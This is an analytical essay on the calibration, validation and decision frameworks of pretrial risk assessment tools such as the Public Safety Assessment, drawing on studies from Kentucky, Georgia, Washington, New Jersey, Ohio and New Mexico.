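The man arrested for felony theft in the earlier example had a score of 4. A judge using the original figures would put his chance of missing court at 31%, when the real chance for people like him might be 23%. The instrument would still rank people as well as before, but it would no longer be well calibrated.

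The 26% comes from people in New York who got summonses and gave a phone number. Applying it to people whom police have arrested and booked is an assumption, and so is applying it equally to every score. A person scores a 6 only with all 7 possible points, which requires a pending charge, a past conviction and at least three earlier missed dates. The trials described above don't show whether such people are harder than others to reach by text or are the ones who most need a reminder.

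The New York trial's 26% reduction also applies to missing one particular hearing, while the PSA's 40% is the share of people who missed at least one hearing before the case ended. If a person has five hearings and the same chance of missing each one, a 40% chance of missing at least one implies a 9.7% chance each time. A 26% reduction lowers this to 7.2%, and the chance of missing at least one of the five becomes 1 − (1 − 0.072)⁵, or about 31%. This would put the top group level with the old rate for a score of 4 instead of slightly below it.

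Finally, some courts were already reminding people of their court dates when the PSA's data were collected. Jefferson County, Colorado, for example, started its permanent reminder program in 2006, and Colorado supplied one of the nine datasets. Where the old figures already include the benefit of reminders, a court that adjusts for it would be counting it twice.

Even with these caveats, the error could be large enough that a score of 6 now means roughly what a score of 4 meant in the development data. Whether this changes how judges treat defendants depends on the local grid, since many judges act on its recommendation rather than on the percentage.

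### Does stricter treatment cause failures?

The argument's last claim is that a judge who responds to an inflated risk estimate can make matters worse. The strongest evidence concerns detention. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) examined misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. Its data covered more than 380,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Findings from Harris County* (2017).

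Heaton and colleagues first compared detained and released defendants who had the same initial bail amount and similar charges, criminal histories and personal characteristics. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to get a jail sentence. In the eighteen months after the bail hearing, they also had about 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges.

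The comparison could still miss differences that aren't in the records, such as whether a person has a supportive family, so the researchers also used the day of the week of the bail hearing. People whose hearing was later in the week were more likely to post bail, perhaps because payday and the weekend made it easier for relatives to find the money. The day of the hearing should otherwise have little to do with whether someone commits a crime months later. The results of this second analysis were in the same direction, which makes it more likely that detention was a cause.

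These effects can also raise a person's next score. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with no record cannot pay her bail, pleads guilty to a misdemeanour and gets a 30-day jail sentence. If police arrest her again, the PSA gives her 1 point towards rearrest for the conviction and 2 for the sentence. These points raise her rearrest score from 1 to 3. In the development data, the rearrest rate was 10% for people who scored 1 and 23% for people who scored 3. Some of the difference may reflect a real increase in risk that detention caused. But if she pleaded guilty only to get out of jail, the points also reflect a decision that had little to do with how dangerous she was.

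A second test comes from the same county, where a lawsuit over misdemeanour bail led to a sudden increase in releases in 2017. In *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform*, Heaton (2022) treated this increase as a natural experiment and found that new prosecutions of the affected defendants fell by 6%. The fall was modest, but opponents of the reform had feared a rise.

The Harris County evidence leaves some gaps. It covers misdemeanours, while much of the argument about risk instruments concerns felonies. It also follows people for longer than most misdemeanour cases last, so many of the new charges came after the original case had ended and would not count as pretrial failures. Finally, it measures the effects of jail, while many high scores lead to supervision. These studies don't test whether extra appointments or an electronic monitor cause people to fail, though that is plausible.

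### Colorado's forecasts and what happened

Koepke and Robinson also looked for signs that forecasts were already too high. Their main example is the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT), which sorts people into four risk categories. According to the manual's forecasts, 5%, 15%, 23% and 49% of people in the respective categories will miss court.

The article compares these forecasts with later results from Denver and from Mesa County, in the west of the state. In the highest category, between 15% and 23% of people missed court, so the forecast of 49% was two to three times the actual rate. The actual rate was close to the rates given in the manual for the two middle categories.

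This is a big discrepancy, and a judge who took the 49% literally would have been badly misled. But reform didn't necessarily cause the discrepancy.

One reason for doubt is the selective labels problem. In the data used to develop the CPAT, release often depended on money. Once judges had CPAT scores, they may have jailed the people in the highest category who worried them most and released the others. The observed rate of missed court dates would then fall even if no individual had become more likely to come to court. Selection can also raise the rate, since a county that stops using money bail may release people whom judges would previously have held because of a warning sign that the score doesn't include.

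Developers and counties may also measure missed court dates differently. In Santa Clara County, 10% to 15% of the public defender's scheduled court dates ended in a warrant for non-appearance, but nearly a third of clients got at least one such warrant during 2022. If a developer counts people who missed any date and a county reports the share of hearings missed, the forecast will look far too high even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Location matters too. The CPAT's forecasts came from pooled cases in ten Colorado counties, and there is no reason to expect Denver or Mesa to match the average.

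The low-risk categories are even harder to reconcile with the theory, because the CPAT did not overstate missed court dates in them. If reforms had made everyone more likely to come to court, the forecasts should have been too high in every category. Pretrial staff may have supervised people with the highest scores most closely, and this may have helped them come to court. That would support Koepke and Robinson, since the old forecasts would not account for the benefit of help that people now receive.

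The small sample used to develop the CPAT could also explain the Denver and Mesa results, even if reform had no effect. The developers used fewer than 2,000 cases, and only a small part of the sample fell into the highest category. An instrument fitted to so few cases tends to exaggerate the differences between groups because it picks up some chance patterns. In new cases, the highest group then looks less risky than expected and the lowest group somewhat riskier.

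Colorado's statewide reminder program cannot explain the Denver figures, which date from 2013 and 2014. The program's start-up money came in the 2018–19 budget year, and Denver County Court is still an exception to it (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025). Local staff may have phoned or supervised people, and a 2013 state law had directed courts to rely less on money bail. The comparison doesn't separate these possible explanations.

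The printed shares of Denver defendants in the four categories for 2014 add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The failure rates may still be right, but nobody can use these shares to calculate a reliable average for the whole group.

### The PSA's two samples

The article's other comparison is between failure rates in the two samples used for the PSA. Developers usually work out the points on one set of cases, the development sample, and check them on another, the validation sample. The rate of missed court dates was clearly higher in the development sample, but the rate of new arrests differed little between the two.

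The gap between the two samples doesn't by itself show that reform had an effect, because the validation cases may have come from courts that were slower to issue warrants. But the pattern fits the evidence on reminders, which help people get to court and have no obvious effect on crime.

The zombie objection is therefore fairly strong for failure to appear, where cheap measures have a known effect, but much weaker for rearrest, which matters most when a judge is considering preventive detention. If the 6% fall in prosecutions in Harris County applied to PSA rearrest rates, the rate for the highest score would fall from 55% to about 52%. Rearrest rates can also change for other reasons, such as a general fall in crime or a change in how police use arrests, but these are not consequences of bail reform and could make an old forecast too low as easily as too high.

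### Forecasts that escape the objection

Koepke and Robinson say that their objection would not apply to a forecast updated with data from after a reform. A county could, for example, keep the PSA's inputs and replace the old failure rate for each score with the rate it now observes. Later studies have tested several instruments on newer cases.

Updating takes time, however. Suppose a county starts sending text reminders of court dates in January and its felony cases take about a year to finish. The county won't know how many people missed a date until well into the following year, and it will take longer to have enough people with each score to calculate a reliable rate. Until then, its judges either use the old figures or guess at a correction. Many places adopted an instrument as part of the same reform that was supposed to reduce failures, so the first judges there to use the scores had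 no local data from the new system.

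## How accurate are the scores, and have they aged as the critique predicted?

Researchers have tested the PSA on newer cases in more than a dozen places. In most of them, people with higher scores failed more often than people with lower scores, so the instrument still ranks people better than chance. But the failure rate for a given score differs greatly from place to place, and the rates in the PSA's development data are too high for some courts and too low for others.

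### What newer cases show

Two detailed tests come from Fulton County, Georgia, which includes Atlanta, and Pierce County, Washington. Neither county was using the PSA at the time, so the scores could not have influenced the judges. DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, took people booked into the Fulton County jail on new charges in 2017 and 2018 and calculated the scores they would have received. Of 33,904 people with usable records, 20,209 got out before their cases ended, and the researchers followed them until the end of 2019. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023) covers the same two years in Pierce County, with 4,111 released people, all facing felony charges.

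Kentucky began using the PSA statewide in July 2013. Its figures cover 164,597 released cases from then until December 2014.

The tables below compare the three places with the PSA's development data. The first shows the share of people who missed court at each failure-to-appear score.

| Failure-to-appear score | Development data | Kentucky | Fulton County | Pierce County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
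| 1 | 10% | 8% | 9% | 23% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 21% | 36% |
| 4 | 31% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| 5 | 35% | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| 6 | 40% | 32% | 39% | 44% |
| AUC | – | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The second shows the share with a new arrest at each rearrest score. (For a score of 2 in Fulton County, the printed rate is 20.8%, but the counts beside it give 20.3%.)

| Rearrest score | Development data | Kentucky | Fulton County | Pierce County |
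|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% | 29% | 28% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 48% | 20% | 45% | 39% |
| 6 | 55% | 26% | 52% | 45% |
| AUC | – | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The man arrested for felony theft in the earlier example has a failure-to-appear score of 4 and a rearrest score of 3. In the development data, 31% of people with the same scores missed court and 23% were arrested again. In Kentucky the rates were 20% and 11%. In Fulton County they were 21% and 29%, so there he would be more likely to be arrested again than to miss court.

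Kentucky's rates are lower than the development rates at every score, and for rearrest they are half as high or less. The low rates seem to predate Kentucky's 2011 bail reform law, although the gap looks like the effect of reform that Koepke and Robinson predicted. In a three-month sample from the summer of 2009, about 8% of released defendants in Kentucky missed court and 7% had a new arrest. In 2013 and 2014, the figures were 15% for missed court and 11% for new arrests. The two counts may use different definitions, but they show no drop in failures. A Kentucky judge who relied on the development rates would have badly overestimated risk, probably because Kentucky differs from the other places in the data, for instance in how readily police make arrests.

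In Fulton County, the development data understated the rearrest rate at scores 1 to 4, which cover 92% of the people released, and slightly overstated it at 5 and 6. Its rates for missed court dates were about right at most scores but around 10 percentage points too high at 4 and 5. People with scores of 3, 4 and 5 missed court at nearly the same rate, so a judge there would learn little from the difference between those scores.

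The failure-to-appear scale did worst in Pierce County. People with a score of 4 missed court less often than people with a 2 or a 3, and even at the lowest score, 23% missed a date. The scale's AUC was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advised the county to check the scale again if it adopted the PSA. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), on a South Dakota county, goes further and recommends limiting the scale's use.

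Violent rearrest varies even more. In Fulton County, 7.4% of released people were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with 1.1% in Kentucky. Part of this gap may come from differences in which offences each place counts as violent, since Fulton County staff drew up their own list.

### Places that had changed their bail systems

Data from Fulton and Pierce counties show whether old failure rates hold in a new place, but they are a weaker test of Koepke and Robinson's argument, which is about what happens after a reform.

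New Jersey is a better test because it nearly eliminated money bail in 2017, in one of the country's largest bail reforms. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* summarises a report by the state's courts on people arrested in 2018. Of those with a rearrest score of 1, 9% faced a new charge while on release, as did 53% of those with a score of 6. The rates in the development data were 10% and 55%, so the old forecasts were still nearly exact at both ends of the scale.

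Data from Lucas County, Ohio, give more support to the critique. The county adopted the PSA in January 2015 along with other changes. Between the three years before and the four years after, the share of released people who missed court fell from 30% to 24%, the share with a new arrest from 20% to 15%, and the share with a new violent arrest from 6% to 4%. Failure rates from before 2015 would therefore have overstated all three risks in the later period. The evidence on reminders gave no reason to expect the fall in rearrests.

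But the people booked in the two periods differed. After the change, the jail booked about 1,600 fewer people a year, and more of them faced serious charges. Crime, policing and the county's other reforms could also have affected the rates. The researchers tried to reproduce the results of a 2016 evaluation of Lucas County but could not.

The newest results come from *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), which examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts that already used the PSA. Of people with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 10% missed court, the same rate as in the data used to develop the PSA. Of those with the highest score, 51.5% missed court, compared with 40% in the development data. Rearrest rates rose from 8% at the lowest score to about 40% at the highest, compared with 55% at the highest score in the development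 data. So for people with the highest scores, the old data overstated the risk of a new arrest but understated the risk of missing court, whereas the evidence on court reminders would suggest that they overstated it.

The New Mexico sample is seriously limited because it covers only two districts, which may not be typical of the state. The researchers began with 53,268 potential cases but set most of them aside because the jail records in the other districts were unreliable.

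Data from Bernalillo County, New Mexico's largest, also allow a partial check on whether the scores have become worse at ranking defendants by risk. A 2021 study of 10,289 felony cases found an AUC of 0.64 for both missed court dates and rearrest, and 0.57 for violence. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* used 22,387 felony cases running to June 2023 and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 across the same three outcomes. With three more years of cases added, the scores ranked defendants about as well overall as before, although pooling all six years could hide a decline in the later ones.

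The PSA's use of age does look doubtful. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the rearrest total, as much as a past jail sentence. In Bernalillo County, the later study found virtually no correlation between the PSA's age items and the outcomes they are supposed to predict, and in Kentucky the correlation between young age and rearrest was zero. This doesn't quite prove that the 2 points are a mistake, because young people have had less time to build up a record. Age could still help predict rearrest among people with the same record, even if young defendants as a group are rearrested no more often than older ones.

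Koepke and Robinson thought that old forecasts would be systematically too high. That fits Lucas County, but New Jersey's rearrest rates barely differ from the old ones, and the other places differ in both directions. Among people in Fulton and Pierce counties with a failure-to-appear score of 1, 9% missed court in one county and 23% in the other over the same two years. That gap is far larger than the effect of any reminder program. Koepke and Robinson's advice that judges should not trust failure rates from other places and earlier years holds up better than their claim that the forecasts would be too high.

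### Why a good AUC does not answer the critique

Supporters of the PSA often cite its AUC as evidence that it works. Sonoma County (2023) used a common set of labels in which an AUC below 0.55 is poor, 0.55 to 0.63 is fair, 0.64 to 0.70 is good, and anything higher is excellent. By this standard, most results for the PSA are fair or good. In Thurston County, Washington, for example, the AUCs were 0.67 for missed court dates, 0.68 for rearrest and 0.64 for violent rearrest.

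However, the AUC measures only whether people who failed tended to have higher scores than people who did not. The 100-person example from the opening section shows how little it reveals about outdated failure rates. In that example, police rearrested 8 of the 20 people labelled high risk and 8 of the 80 labelled low risk, which matched the manual's rates of 40% and 10%. Suppose a reform now cuts everyone's risk by a quarter:

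| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total | Manual's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 6 | 14 | 20 | 40% | 30% |
| Labelled low risk | 6 | 74 | 80 | 10% | 7.5% |
| All released | 12 | 88 | 100 | | |

There are now 12 × 88 = 1,056 pairs of one person who was rearrested and one who was not. The rearrested person has the higher label in 6 × 74 = 444 of them. The two have the same label in another 528 (6 × 14 plus 6 × 74), and each of these counts as half, which adds 264. The AUC is (444 + 264)/1,056, or 0.67, compared with 0.68 before the reform.

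The manual now overstates every risk by a third, an error the AUC does not detect. The scale in Pierce County has the opposite problem. It ranks people poorly, but the development data give nearly the right rate of missed court dates at a score of 4 or 5.

Critics also misread the AUC, which measures how well an instrument ranks people by risk, not the share of people it classifies correctly. NACDL, for example, concludes from AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7 that even the best instruments "err 30 to 40 percent of the time". In the original 100-person example, the AUC was 0.68, and the labels were wrong for 20 people: the 12 labeled high-risk who had no new arrest and the 8 labeled low-risk who did.

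### Are the scores ranks or probabilities?

A defender of the PSA can reply that the scores were only ever meant to compare groups, not to give probabilities. People with a 6 fail more often as a group than people with a 5, and this remains true if a reform lowers everyone's risk. NACDL, a critic of the instruments, similarly describes risk categories as comparisons between groups.

This reply is correct about the arithmetic, since the PSA's calculation does not produce a percentage. But the instrument's supporters sometimes describe its scores as probabilities. In their study of Fulton County, DeMichele and colleagues write that the PSA estimates the likelihood of each outcome, and explain likelihood as "predicted probability". Some courts also print success rates next to the scores.

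A bigger difficulty is that courts attach consequences to fixed scores. Suppose a county decides that a 31% chance of missing court justifies weekly check-ins, so it requires them for everyone with a failure-to-appear score of 4 or more. If reminders then lower the rate at a score of 4 to 23%, people with that score must still check in every week, even though the county didn't require check-ins for people with a 3, whose risk was 20%. The scores still rank people in the same order, but the county is now supervising people whose risk is well below the level it chose.

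A court could avoid this by using the scores only as ranks. If it had enough staff to supervise 100 people, for example, it could choose the 100 with the highest scores, whatever their actual risk. That may be reasonable for a limited service, but it is harder to defend for detention, because a person would stay in jail for being riskier than other defendants that month, even if the risk was small.

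### Moving the scale

Koepke and Robinson's remedy is recalibration. A county would compare how often people with each score failed before its reform with how often they fail now. It would then shift the scale so that each recommendation applies to the same level of risk as before.

Kentucky's rates of missed court dates show how this could work, if the development data stand in for the "before" figures. People who scored 2 in Kentucky missed court about as often as people who scored 1 in the development data. A 4 in Kentucky corresponds to a 3 in the development data, and a 6 to a 4. To use recommendations written for the development rates, Kentucky would therefore have to lower most failure-to-appear scores by one point and the highest by two. It would have to lower rearrest scores further, since a 4 in Kentucky corresponds to a 2.

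In Fulton County, recalibration would make many of the rearrest recommendations stricter. People who scored 3 there had a rearrest rate of 29%, close to the rate for a score of 4 in the development data. Recalibrating to get more people released would likely have the opposite effect in some places.

A county that recalibrates also has to work out why its failure rates changed. Suppose people who score a 6 now miss court less often because a pretrial officer phones them every week. If the county lowers their scores to match, they no longer qualify for the calls and start missing court more often again. To avoid this, the county would need to know how often these people would miss court without the calls, which its new data cannot show if everyone who scores a 6 gets them.

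No one seems to have counted how many courts nationwide recalibrate their instruments. Under professional standards, pretrial agencies should routinely check that an instrument is valid for local defendants, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research notes. But these reviews mostly check whether failure rates rise with the scores and whether the scores work equally well for different groups, and an instrument can pass both tests even if the failure rates attached to its scores are wrong. In New Mexico, for example, Severson and colleagues recommended better records, regular retesting and more information for judges about uncertainty, but not adjusting the scale. Virginia and Colorado have revised their instruments, but with years between versions, and the PSA's points have not changed.

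### The people whom judges did not release

All the failure rates above come from people who were released from jail. This limitation, known as the selective labels problem, affects tests of an instrument as much as its construction.

In Fulton County, judges detained 860 of the 1,326 people with a rearrest score of 6 until their cases ended, so the 52% rearrest rate comes from the other 466. The judges may have released the people who had a job waiting or a relative in the courtroom, in which case the rate would have been higher if all 1,326 had been released. But if release depended mainly on who could pay, the rate would have been about the same. The scores and outcomes do not show which is true.

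The data lack outcomes for detained people, both those who would have succeeded if released and those who would have failed. NACDL argues that omitting the first group makes the instruments exaggerate risk. But the failure rate for a given score is too high only if the detained people with that score were safer than the released ones. If judges have any skill at spotting risk that the score misses, the rate is too low.

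The best-known attempt to deal with the problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. They trained a machine-learning model, far more complex than the PSA, on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would fail if released. They then made use of the differences between judges, some of whom release many more people than others despite seeing similar defendants.

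Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick the 10 riskiest to detain. That leaves 80 people, the same number the strict judge released. The lenient judge released all 80, so the researchers know what they did and don't have to guess how a detained person would have behaved. If fewer of these 80 failed than of the strict judge's 80, the model's selections were better than the strict judge's.

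This method can only estimate the effects of detaining more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges had jailed, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes using similar people who were released. They checked how much their results depended on these filled-in outcomes, but such checks can't fully replace the missing data.

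In their simulation, a court that followed the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" in the main analysis means failure to appear, because New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. *Smart decarceration*, by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, gives lower figures for the same study, with nearly 20% less crime or almost 25% more people released.

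The model's advantage came partly from judges' mistakes with the riskiest defendants. Judges released about half of the riskiest 1%, and 63% of those released were arrested again, though only 5% were arrested for a violent crime.

These gains come from a simulation in which the model makes every decision and nobody overrides it, whereas a real judge sees a recommendation and may ignore it. The simulation also assumes that judges aim only to prevent the outcome the model predicts, but a judge who releases a risky defendant charged with something trivial may think detention would be disproportionate. The figures are not evidence for the PSA, which is a different tool from Kleinberg's model.

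DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque ran a similar simulation with the PSA's rearrest score. They used records of 28,188 people admitted to a large county jail system in the south-east in 2017 and 2018. Judges had released 71% of them, and 22% of those released were rearrested. Using 18 facts about each person, including age, record, current charge and whether the court set bail, the researchers estimated that 24% of the detained people would have been rearrested if released.

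They then tested simple rules. Releasing everyone with a rearrest score of 3 or less and detaining everyone else would have reduced detentions by 7% and new arrests by 13%. Raising the cutoff to 4 would have reduced detentions by 69% but increased new arrests by 24%. Releasing everyone would have increased new arrests by 46%.

The rule does better on both counts because it releases low scorers whom judges had jailed and jails everyone with a score of 4 or more whom judges had released. The man in the theft case, with his score of 3, would go home. If he had one pending charge, he would score 5 and stay in jail, whatever his lawyer said. In Fulton County, 64% of released people with a rearrest score of 4 had no new arrest, so this rule would probably jail many people who would not have been arrested again. The simulation counts only arrests before the case ends, so it leaves out any later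 crime that detention causes.

The estimates for detained people depend on judges having known nothing important that was missing from the 18 facts. A newer study suggests that such assumptions matter a great deal. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 to predict missed court dates, and handled the detained defendants in five different ways:

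- Keep the records as they are, as if everyone in jail would have come to court anyway.
- Count everyone in jail as someone who would have missed court.
- Leave these people out.
- Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them.
- Give each detained person the outcome of the most similar released people.

Each choice is defensible, but none can be verified. The choice changed the models' predictions, sometimes by more than switching to a different type of model. Two developers could therefore use the same records, make different but equally reasonable guesses about people in jail, and give a court quite different forecasts for the same defendant.

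### More accurate than what?

In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk instruments for years, called for their abolition and described their forecasts as "really very weak guesses about the future". *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) was the main reply. It grew out of an open letter endorsed by about twenty researchers, including Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped develop the PSA.

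Desmarais and colleagues argue that the scores' accuracy should be compared with that of a judge who has no instrument. The law requires judges to consider whether a defendant will return to court and whether he is dangerous, so they would still have to make predictions if the scores were abolished. A judge usually has a few minutes to read the file. Decades of research in several fields have found that statistical predictions are on average more accurate than unaided human ones. A 1996 review covered 136 studies, on subjects ranging from grades to parole.

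They also reject the claim that violent crime before trial is too rare to predict. The instruments predict it much better than chance, they write, and about as well as risk instruments do elsewhere in criminal justice. They do not claim that a validated instrument stays accurate, and they ask courts to retest at reasonable intervals and to check results against convictions or filed charges as well as arrests.

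The comparison with judges is the strongest part of this defence, though much of the evidence for it is indirect. For example, a study of how well counsellors predict grades is weak evidence of how well judges predict missed court dates. NACDL said about three years earlier that research had not yet shown the instruments to be better than judges. It cited a study in which COMPAS predicted new crimes no better than members of the public who had read a short description of each person. Desmarais and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 that favour statistical prediction. For bail, the most direct comparisons are simulations like Kleinberg's, which have the limits described above.

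Being more accurate than a judge is also compatible with being wrong about most of the people whom an instrument singles out. NACDL reports that between 8.6% and 11% of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new arrest for a violent charge within six months of release. About nine in ten did not. Results from particular places vary:

| Place | Violent rearrest with the flag | Violent rearrest without the flag |
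|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, first six months of use | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Kentucky, July 2013 to December 2014 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Harris County, Texas, 2017–2019 | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| Cook County, Illinois | 1% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014). The foundation paid for the PSA's development, and its figures make the flag look far better than the later count from the same state. The two periods overlap, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted violent arrests or assigned the flag. The Cook County figures come from a bail fund director quoted in The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*.

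Flagged people in Harris County were almost three times as likely as others to have a new arrest for violence, yet 90% of those flagged had none. Desmarais and colleagues point out that people know about such high success rates largely through research on the instruments, and that defence lawyers can cite these rates. They say that typically no more than 1% to 3% of all released people have a violent arrest before trial, although the figure was 7% to 8% in Fulton and Pierce counties.

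The number of violent arrests a court could prevent by jailing people with the flag depends on how many people have it. Suppose a court with Harris County's rates releases 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the flag. About 5 of those 50 and about 34 of the other 950 will have a new arrest for violence. If the court had instead jailed all 50, it would have prevented about 5 of the 39 violent arrests and held about 45 people who would not have been arrested for violence.

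## Who decides what a score leads to?

Someone has to judge whether preventing 5 violent arrests is worth jailing 45 people who would not have been arrested for violence, because statistics can't settle it. Courts that use the PSA make such judgments in advance with a decision-making framework, a locally written grid that converts the scores into a recommendation for a release condition or detention. The PSA assigns points the same way everywhere, but the frameworks differ, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different places.

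### New Jersey's grid

The grid below comes from New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). A dash marks a combination that the PSA's points cannot produce.

| Failure-to-appear score | Rearrest score 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizance | Recognizance | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Recognizance | Recognizance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | – |
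| 3 | – | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | No release |
| 4 | – | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | No release |
| 5 | – | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 plus home detention or electronic monitor | No release |
| 6 | – | – | – | No release | No release | No release |

A person with a rearrest score of 4 and a failure-to-appear score of 3 therefore gets monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one meeting with a pretrial officer each month. Level 1 requires only the monthly call, and level 3 requires a call and a meeting every other week. Everyone who is released gets automatic reminders of court dates.

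The man arrested for felony theft in the earlier example has a failure-to-appear score of 4 and a rearrest score of 3, so he would get level 1. If he also had another charge pending, his rearrest score would be 5 and he would get level 3.

Staff reach this grid only at the ninth of twelve steps. At several of the earlier steps, the charge alone decides the recommendation. Charges of murder, first-degree robbery or carjacking, for example, lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. So does a charge from a long list of other offences, such as aggravated assault, if the person also faces a firearm charge. Two earlier arrests with charges still pending normally have the same effect. After the grid, some charges raise the recommendation by a level. A charge of carrying a handgun without a permit would move the man from level 1 to level 2.

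A "No Release Recommended" result leads to detention only if a prosecutor asks for it and a judge holds a hearing and orders it.

### What a cut-off decides

In the simulation of a large south-eastern jail system described earlier, raising the cutoff for detention by one point would have kept about 5,100 people out of jail. Detaining everyone with a rearrest score of 4 or more would have jailed about 7,600 of the 28,188 people, while detaining only those with a 5 or 6 would have jailed about 2,500. The scores and their AUC are the same under both rules.

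The stricter rule would also have prevented about 1,600 people from being rearrested before their cases ended. A court that chose it would in effect jail about three people for each one it kept from being rearrested. Some readers will find that acceptable and others won't, and more accurate data would not make them agree.

Writing a framework also requires weighing different harms against each other. New Jersey recommends no release for a failure-to-appear score of 6, for a rearrest score of 6, and for a violence flag together with a violent charge. In the PSA's development data, 40% of people with a failure-to-appear score of 6 missed court, and 55% of people with a rearrest score of 6 were rearrested. At the lowest level that triggers the violence flag, only 4.3% were rearrested for a violent crime. Giving all three groups the same recommendation makes sense if a violent crime is many times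 worse than a missed hearing or a shoplifting arrest. Most people would probably agree that it is worse, but deciding how many times worse requires a moral judgment.

The cut-off for missed court dates is the hardest to defend. The 40% figure comes from old data, and New Jersey now sends everyone it releases the kind of reminders that have reduced missed dates elsewhere.

Koepke and Robinson argue that setting these cut-offs is a moral and political choice about how much risk the public should bear so that people without a conviction can stay free. They object that officials make this choice with little public scrutiny, and that the result looks like a technical finding. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that has studied the instruments with defence lawyers and other groups, takes a similar view. Its *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* describes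 the labels "low" and "high" as policy decisions, and points out that a 20% chance of missing court might lead to detention where officials tolerate less risk.

The way New Jersey wrote its framework fits this description fairly well. *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2022) puts the courts' administrative director in charge of the program that assesses defendants and makes recommendations. The state's judiciary developed the framework with a team of PSA experts, according to the research organisation MDRC. Elsewhere, Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* calls for a local policy team to draw up the grid. In *Judging Risk*, the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan note that criminal justice lacks the regulation found in other areas of law, such as rules on assessment criteria, peer review and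 how courts should review the results.

But a written grid is also easier to criticise than the instinct of individual judges, which it replaced. Anyone can read New Jersey's grid and object that a score of 5 should lead to level 2 instead of level 3. A judge who set bail by instinct also had a cut-off, but nobody could look it up, and it may have changed from day to day. Koepke and Robinson's complaint is therefore stronger as an argument about who should write the grid than as an argument against having one.

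The law professor Christopher Slobogin (2023) argues that judges should normally have to follow the results of a properly validated algorithm, and that jail and prison populations could then fall drastically without a significant rise in crime. Such a rule would give more power to the people who set the cut-offs, because judges would have less freedom to depart from a bad cut-off.

### New Jersey's forecast for 2017

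Koepke and Robinson's main evidence that a framework can produce unexpected results is a table comparing the share of New Jersey defendants forecast to get each outcome with the share who actually got it in 2017, the first year of the state's reform.

| Outcome | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26.9% | 7.5% |
| Detention | 5.1% | 18.1% |

In New Jersey, detention was about three and a half times as common as forecast, and release on recognizance was less than a third as common as forecast. The state's jail population still fell.

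Koepke and Robinson acknowledge competing explanations for the gap. Judges may have been stricter than the framework. Prosecutors also affect detention, because a New Jersey judge can consider it only after a prosecutor files a motion. Officials also made the framework stricter during the year.

The people scored may also have differed from those in the forecast. In New Jersey, police can charge someone with a summons, which lets the person go home, or seek a complaint-warrant from a judge or another authorised officer. Only people charged on a complaint-warrant are scored, and they must go to the county jail for up to 48 hours while pretrial staff prepare a recommendation (New Jersey Attorney General, 2016). If police responded to the reform by issuing summonses in more of the minor cases, the people left to be scored would have faced more serious charges or had longer records. Fewer of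 them would have qualified for release on recognizance, even if every judge followed the framework exactly.

We can't distinguish between these explanations using the two columns. But the PSA's points did not change in 2017, so New Jersey's voters could not have learned from even a perfect validation study of the scores how many people the new system would detain.

### How the recommendations changed

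New Jersey's officials began revising the framework within weeks of its introduction. It originally recommended detention for the highest-risk defendants or, if the judge rejected that, release on strict conditions. In one early case, a trial court refused the state's request to detain a defendant known as C.W. and ordered release on conditions. New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) explained that the two-part wording was meant to present detention as the preferred option. On 2 March 2017 the courts' acting administrative director changed the wording to "No Release Recommended" in a memo. This gave judges much plainer advice to detain without changing any defendant's score.

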